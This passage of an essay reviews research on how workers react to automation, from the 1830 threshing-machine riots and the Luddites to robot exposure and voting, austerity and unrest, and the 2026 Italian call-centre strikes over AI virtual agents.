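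The estimate of riots per machine is too high to take literally, because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records include only one machine in nine, the effect was closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

The riots had other causes besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached England. Landowners had also enclosed much of the common land where labourers had kept animals, and machines were more strongly associated with riots in the areas with the most enclosure. Voth told the American Economic Association that the process resembled a wildfire, in which someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry".

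In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence because it doesn't use the soil method, but it makes sense that labourers who could leave for factory work had less reason to riot.

The unrest occurred without mass unemployment. Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, although many labourers who still had work must have lost pay. Two points is still far more than the 0.06 points that lost customer service jobs could have added to American unemployment so far.

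### The Luddites and what machine-breaking achieved

English workers had attacked machines long before 1830. Sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill at Limehouse in London in 1768, and textile workers rioted in Lancashire in 1779. The best-known machine-breakers, the Luddites, rose against textile machinery between 1811 and 1813. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) report in *Political machinery* that the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808. The historian Paul Mantoux, whom they cite, concluded that such resistance "obviously had no chance of success".

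Frey and colleagues don't think the rioters were foolish. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent. Real wages rose by only 14 per cent while working hours rose by about 20 per cent, so hourly pay fell by around 5 per cent. Some economic historians give more optimistic wage figures. Hand-loom weavers did much worse than average, and many of those who found other work moved into farm labour, which paid less than weaving once had.

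In the twentieth century, by contrast, American telephone operators and dockworkers lost jobs to machines without anything like the riots of 1830. Caprettini and Voth's explanation is that these changes were fairly gradual and affected a small part of the workforce, whereas threshing had been the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties. Frey and colleagues argue instead that growing industries and better education let most displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, but this fits the older operators less well, since many of them never worked again.

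Riots may sometimes slow technological change. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The abstract of the published version omits this finding, so it should be considered tentative.

### Robots and the vote for radical parties

Unlike farm labourers in 1830, people who lose work to machines today can usually vote. Frey and colleagues tested whether such workers responded through their votes in the 2016 American presidential election. They compared the change in the Republican share of the vote since 2012 in 3,108 counties with the number of industrial robots added between 2011 and 2015, which they estimated from each area's mix of industries. The table shows the extra gain for Donald Trump associated with one more robot per thousand workers.

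| What the comparison allows for | Extra gain for Trump |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2.0 points |
| Local labour market and population | 1.0 point |
| Also manufacturing, routine jobs, offshoring and Chinese imports | 1.2 points |
| Also differences between states | 0.5 points |
| All of these, with robots predicted from each area's industries in 1980 | 1.3 points |

Frey and colleagues prefer the last estimate. It implies that a county more exposed to robots than three-quarters of counties moved about 0.9 points further towards Trump than a county less exposed than three-quarters of them. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won the election if robot use had hardly grown in those years.

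The study is reasonable evidence that robots helped Trump, but poor evidence that they decided the result. In the calculation, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by 0.01 per cent of the vote, and without Pennsylvania she loses the election. If the true effect was the 0.5 points in the fourth row, she gains only Michigan.

The effects of robots are difficult to separate from those of trade because factory workers lost jobs to both, and Trump blamed trade and barely mentioned technology. Frey and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they allowed for Chinese imports and offshoring, partly because the areas with the most robots were often not the ones that faced the most imports. But no adjustment can separate the two causes when they combine, as when an American factory closes because an automated factory abroad undercuts it.

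Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to automation from the jobs a similar person would probably have had before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adding robots. They did not rely on voters' current jobs, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. Voters with more exposure gave more support to the radical right, even after allowing for globalisation, hostility to immigrants and traditional values.

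In an earlier paper, Anelli and the same colleagues found that exposed voters were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. These feelings could lead people to cast a protest vote or not to vote at all.

Colantone thinks the politics of automation should be easier than those of trade. He told Bocconi University that competition from imports ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that buy robots tend to be successful, so there is money to help the people who lose out. This is only partly true of virtual agents, because the money can be far from the people who lose their jobs, as when a bank in Milan replaces an outsourced call centre in Sicily.

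Job loss does not necessarily move voters to the right. Stanig suspects that voters shifted right partly because unions have declined, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, though he was still collecting the data to test this. Office workers may react much as factory workers do. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, a 2025 study, links support for right-wing populist parties to graduates' sense that technology threatens them. This finding is more relevant to virtual agents than research on welding robots is, but no comparable study has measured how displaced call centre workers vote.

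### Unemployment, spending cuts and protest

The evidence that unemployment leads to unrest is mixed. *Are the unhappy unemployed to blame for unrest?* used several surveys from the Arab world and found that unemployed people were no more likely than employed people to have joined the Arab Spring protests. Unemployment could still have contributed to the protests. A worker may march because his brother can't find a job, and comparing employed and unemployed people would miss that effect.

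Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year on average when government spending was rising, 2.7 when governments cut it by more than 3 per cent of GDP, and about four when they cut it by 5 per cent or more. Tax rises made little difference.

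Spending cuts mattered more for unrest than a weak economy did. For a country of ten million people whose economy is shrinking by 2 per cent, increasing the cuts from 1 to 10 per cent of GDP raises the predicted number of incidents from 0.11 to 0.72 a year. If the economy instead shrinks by 10 per cent and cuts stay at 1 per cent of GDP, the predicted number rises to only 0.27. The link between cuts and unrest also held when Ponticelli and Voth controlled for changes in unemployment, for which they had comparable figures after 1970.

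Governments often cut spending in a crisis that would have caused protests anyway. To separate the effect of the cuts from that of the crisis, Ponticelli and Voth used only the part of each country's cuts that could be predicted from its neighbours' earlier budgets. They found an effect on unrest about ten times larger than without this step. Such a large difference is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

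In France in 1995, most protests came just after the prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented parliament with a plan for cuts. The timing suggests that cuts are so provocative because they give people a decision to oppose, someone who made it and a chance of reversing it. A slow rise in unemployment provides none of these. Virtual agents could still cause unrest indirectly if job losses cut tax revenue so much that governments reduced benefits or pensions, but their effect on employment is not nearly that large yet.

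### What makes displaced workers act together

Farm labourers in 1830 lost the same work in the same villages every winter, whereas American customer service jobs are disappearing across the country, mostly because employers do not replace people who leave. A school leaver who never gets a call centre job has no dismissed colleagues to protest with, and may not know that the job would once have existed.

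In the Philippines and India, by contrast, much of the outsourcing industry is in a few large cities, such as Manila and Bengaluru. If Philippine contact centres and related services cut 5 per cent of their jobs in a year, about 84,000 people would lose work, many of them living near one another. So far, though, the number of these jobs has been growing, as Rogelberg reported.

Call centre workers often can't tell whether they lost their jobs to software, a cheaper country or a client who went elsewhere, so they lack the obvious target that farm workers had in the threshing machine. *Call center e IA, il primo settore che l'algoritmo svuota* (Cavalli, 2026) repeats a Filipino worker's account that half of a department had gone and that the company had recorded the cuts as ordinary redundancies. If this is common, virtual agents will cause more anger than people attribute to them, but less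 organised protest than if workers knew the cause.

Protest also takes organisation. About a third of workers in American contact centres leave each year, so a union would keep losing members. Some staff work from home and never meet, and in many countries few belong to a union. Leaving is usually easier than protesting, as it was for labourers who lived near a factory town. Home care aides are also hard to organise, because most work alone in clients' houses.

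Nurses have strong unions and work in places that can't run without them, so they can bargain over AI before it has taken many of their jobs, as at Kaiser Permanente and Mass General Brigham. Their disputes are not only about virtual agents but also about staffing and patient safety. Call centre workers, by contrast, lose bargaining power as virtual agents get better at answering calls, because a strike then does less harm to their employer.

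Better benefits make losing a job less frightening, but they don't always prevent protest. In Italy, agreements since June 2026 have put more than 3,000 customer service workers on income support, according to Radiocor's *Call center*. Such support can keep workers attached to their employer and in touch with their colleagues, which may make a strike easier to organise than if everyone had left separately.

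### The Italian call centre strikes

Italy has had the largest protests involving virtual agents. In July 2026 unions called a two-week strike over AI in call centres, according to Punto Informatico's *Troppa AI nei call center*. Some protests were tiny. Vecchiet (2026), in *Umetna inteligenca ogroža delovna mesta v klicnih centrih*, reports that about 20 workers attended a rally in Trieste, and that a union official said these workers' jobs were not yet in concrete danger.

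By October, Radiocor was reporting that in the space of two weeks companies had told unions of plans to cut 1,865 jobs, and that another 5,000 redundancies might follow. Talks at the labour ministry failed on 7 October, and the unions called a national strike for 11 November.

According to Radiocor, the unions said that 80 per cent of workers took part and that customer help lines stopped. Employers might give a lower figure, but if the lines did stop, the companies still needed people to run them. The protests did not turn into riots. Elly Schlein, who leads the opposition Democratic Party, joined the rally in Rome. In Turin, 300 workers blew whistles for two hours outside the regional government's tower, under the slogan that AI was stealing their work.

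Besides AI, the unions complained that large companies were giving less work to outsourcing firms and that work was moving abroad (Muñoz Lozano, 2026, *Huelga en Italia exige medidas ante uso de automatización e IA*). These causes overlap, because a bank that installs a virtual agent also buys fewer calls from an outsourcing firm. Nobody has published a figure for the jobs that virtual agents alone have taken, so the strike can be traced partly to fear of AI but not to a known number of workers whom AI replaced.

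Unions and newspapers often said that 10,000 jobs were at risk. The number seems to be the rounded sum (9,865) of 1,865 planned cuts, 3,000 people already on income support and 5,000 redundancies that might follow, so about half of it was a forecast. The share of the industry at risk is also unclear, because Cavalli puts the workforce at about 80,000 and Vecchiet at about 35,000. The lower figure may leave out some kinds of call centre.

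The strikers' circumstances favoured collective action. Cavalli reports that 55 per cent of Italian call centres are in the south, where other work is scarce, and *L'AI minaccia i call center* (Cavallaro, 2026) puts the number of threatened jobs in Sicily alone at 7,000. A union official described the typical worker at risk as a woman of 45 to 55 who works part-time for little more than €1,000 a month. Such a worker is less likely than a 22-year-old to leave for another job and has more to lose if the call centre closes. National unions could also call staff at many companies out on strike on the same day.

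### Support for limits on automation

Most people who dislike automation will never riot or strike, but they may support laws against it. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58 per cent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. The survey predates today's virtual agents, and people who support a limit in principle may not want to pay higher prices for it.

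Spain has gone further than most countries in restricting automated customer service. Cavalli reports that its law 10/2025 forbids companies from making an automated system the only way to reach them and requires them to transfer customers to a person on request. Italy has a similar rule, but only for telecommunications. Customers who want to speak to a person are on the workers' side here, an advantage that machine-breakers never had. But these rules protect jobs only to the extent that customers ask for a person.

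Workers have mostly demanded a share of the gains and control over the change. BIEN, a network of Philippine call centre workers, wants a levy on the productivity gains from AI to pay for a fund for displaced workers, and advance warning from employers before they install the systems. *Call center e AI, contrattare l'algoritmo e riformare il welfare* (Aliperto, 2026) reports that Italian unions asked in July to bargain over the algorithms.

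After the November strike, the Italian unions took their case to parliament. The journalist Federica Meta (2026) reports in *Call center e AI, appello dei sindacati* that they proposed a public register of call centre companies, collective contracts signed by the most representative organisations, and shared legal liability for companies that hire call centres. These measures would make it harder to save money by moving work to a contractor that breaks the rules. They would do less to stop a company from replacing the contractor with a virtual agent, and could encourage it, as limits on offshoring could.
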